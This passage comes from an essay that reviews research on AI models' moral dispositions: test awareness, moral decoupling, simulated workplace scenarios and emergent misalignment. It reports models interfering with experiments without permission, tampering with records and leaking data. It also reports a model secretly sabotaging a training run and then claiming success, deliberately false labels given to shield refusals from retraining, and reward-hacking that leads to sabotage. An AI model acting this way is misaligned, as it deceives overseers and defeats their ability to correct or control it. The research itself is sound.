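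Some researchers can now reduce a model's awareness of testing without relying on what it writes. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% on Anthropic's original test, but the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. The 0% rate therefore overstated how good the model's disposition was. Still, 7% is far below the 96% that some earlier models reached in one version of that test, so probably much of the improvement didn't depend on awareness of testing.

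A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better, either. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to show a difference in either direction.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

If a model's good reasons guide its choices, those reasons and choices should agree. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this agreement in more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as Kohlberg's case of the stolen drug. Other language models sorted the reasons into Kohlberg's six stages and placed 86% of the answers in the top two, where only about 20% of people's reasoning usually falls.

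Overall, the models' stated reasons were strongly associated with their choices (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models repeatedly gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4, a pattern they call moral decoupling. It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in two large models trained for reasoning. It appeared whether the researchers asked for a plain answer, step-by-step reasoning, or the view of a moral philosopher.

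The finding fits the worry that training on ethical cases teaches a model to talk well. The bookkeeping assistant might write a fine paragraph about the supplier's dignity and then recommend saying nothing. But the evidence is weaker than it appears. Assigning a stage to a choice alone is questionable, because a person might refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for a general principle. The models also only stated their choices in response to dilemmas and did not have to act on them.

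Kasat and colleagues also found that each model reasoned at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, which they interpret as a sign of empty rhetoric. I am less sure, because we would also expect a disposition to be stable across situations. To distinguish empty rhetoric from a disposition, they suggest writing dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer recommends the wrong act.

Training Claude on Anthropic's dataset of advice to other people also improved its own behavior when it faced temptation. This suggests that training a model on what to say can change how it acts, although saying the right things doesn't prove that it will act well.

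### Conduct in new settings

Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure by placing models in simulated jobs, with another model playing their colleagues and users. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 classified the results. Three of the scenarios allow a comparison:

- **The experiment.** A research assistant at an AI company has objected to a training run that will remove another model's ability to report on its own states. Its managers have told it that the decision is final.
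- **The records.** Marcus wants help hiding the payment to himself.
- **The leak.** An assistant at an AI company finds evidence that a published safety result is misleading. Its managers tell it to drop the matter.

The table shows the number of runs, out of 20, in which each model interfered with the experiment without permission, tampered with the company's records, or sent confidential information outside the company.

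| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 (11 secretly) | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |

Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment but almost always tampered with the records. A tendency to do what the user asks would explain both results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed roughly the opposite pattern, which would fit a tendency to prevent harm even without permission. A developer who had run only the first scenario might have thought Grok was more trustworthy, while one who had run only the second would have chosen Claude. This is the problem of the mouse and the cheese again, because obedience and good conduct lead to the same behavior in one scenario but different behavior in the other.

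The numbers don't support a ranking of the models. Twenty runs leave wide margins of error, and the researchers refined each scenario by trying it on particular models, so they may have missed versions that would make the others fail. They were also searching for failures, so these rates don't measure how often the failures occur in real use.

In the worst runs, a model acted on a moral objection by deceiving the people it worked for. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to the experiment but reasoned that its managers would restart it if it cancelled openly. Instead, it zeroed out the data that would have changed the other model, so the training ran normally but had no effect. It then reported a success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked detailed questions. GPT-5.5 sometimes went from helping with wrongdoing to intervening without permission. In one run it first helped Marcus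 mislead his investors, then found more evidence and warned them from his laptop after he had told it to stop. It could have avoided both faults by refusing to continue.

#### False labels for a good cause

Claude Opus 4.8 has the best results in the table overall, but it did badly in another experiment. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The models had to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant", and the researchers varied only what they said the labels would be used for.

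When the prompt said that transcripts labelled as refusals would be used to train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt said that the "compliant" transcripts would be used for this instead, the rate fell to 3.3%. Since the transcripts were the same, the expected consequences must have affected the labels. In some of its written reasoning, the model acknowledged the refusal, then chose the false label to protect it.

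Defining the labels more strictly made these errors much rarer. Letting the models decline to give a label also helped, but Opus 4.8 still mislabeled 16.7% of cases under the original definition. Models from other companies usually made far fewer errors, though they might do worse with different transcripts, since the researchers had chosen cases about values that Claude models tend to defend.

This is better evidence for a disposition than a high score on ethical dilemmas would be, because the models protected refusals without being asked, in an unfamiliar task where doing so conflicted with their instructions. But developers don't want this disposition, because caring about surveillance victims led the models to lie. It is as if the bookkeeping assistant had learned to care about suppliers and then forged an invoice to get one of them paid. A curriculum in which the right action is always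 to resist somebody could make this worse. The curriculum should also include cases where the assistant should object openly and then accept the decision, or decline the task and do nothing else.

Some of these cases are hard to score even afterwards. In an early version of the leak scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its concern with its managers and at first accepted their decision. Later, when it found it couldn't contact outsiders itself, it gave a frightened junior colleague the evidence and helped her word a public question. It told her about the risks and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. Lynch and colleagues consider this a failure, but they acknowledge that Claude's constitution is ambiguous here, and they had no reliable way to score the case automatically.

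### After further training

Aristotle adds, in the passage on willing mistakes, that people can forget a state that is merely reasoned but can't forget practical wisdom. Language models fall well short of this standard.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already safety-trained, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. None of the examples discussed ethics. Afterwards, on a selected set of unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AIs should enslave humans. In a control experiment with the same code, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model didn't become hostile.

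The control suggests that the harm came from the character the examples implied, an assistant that secretly harms its users, and not from the code itself. Later training on ordinary material such as mathematics might therefore do less damage, though it can still weaken refusals. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. This helps with repairs, but it also suggests that a model's good character can be quite shallow, since a small amount of training can move it in either direction.

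Bad tendencies can persist in settings that safety training doesn't cover. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat made it behave well in conversations, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the problem was solved. But the model continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

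When developers retest the ordered and shuffled copies after further training, they should compare how much of each copy's improvement remains, as a share of its original gain. In Bhandari and colleagues' first dataset, for instance, about two-thirds of the gain in harmlessness remained after training on helpfulness. If the ordered copy kept a larger share than the shuffled one, the curriculum would have a real advantage, even if the two copies had scored equally at first. The published experiments on ordering ethical or safety cases have not made this comparison, so the part of premise 5 that matters most for a curriculum remains untested.
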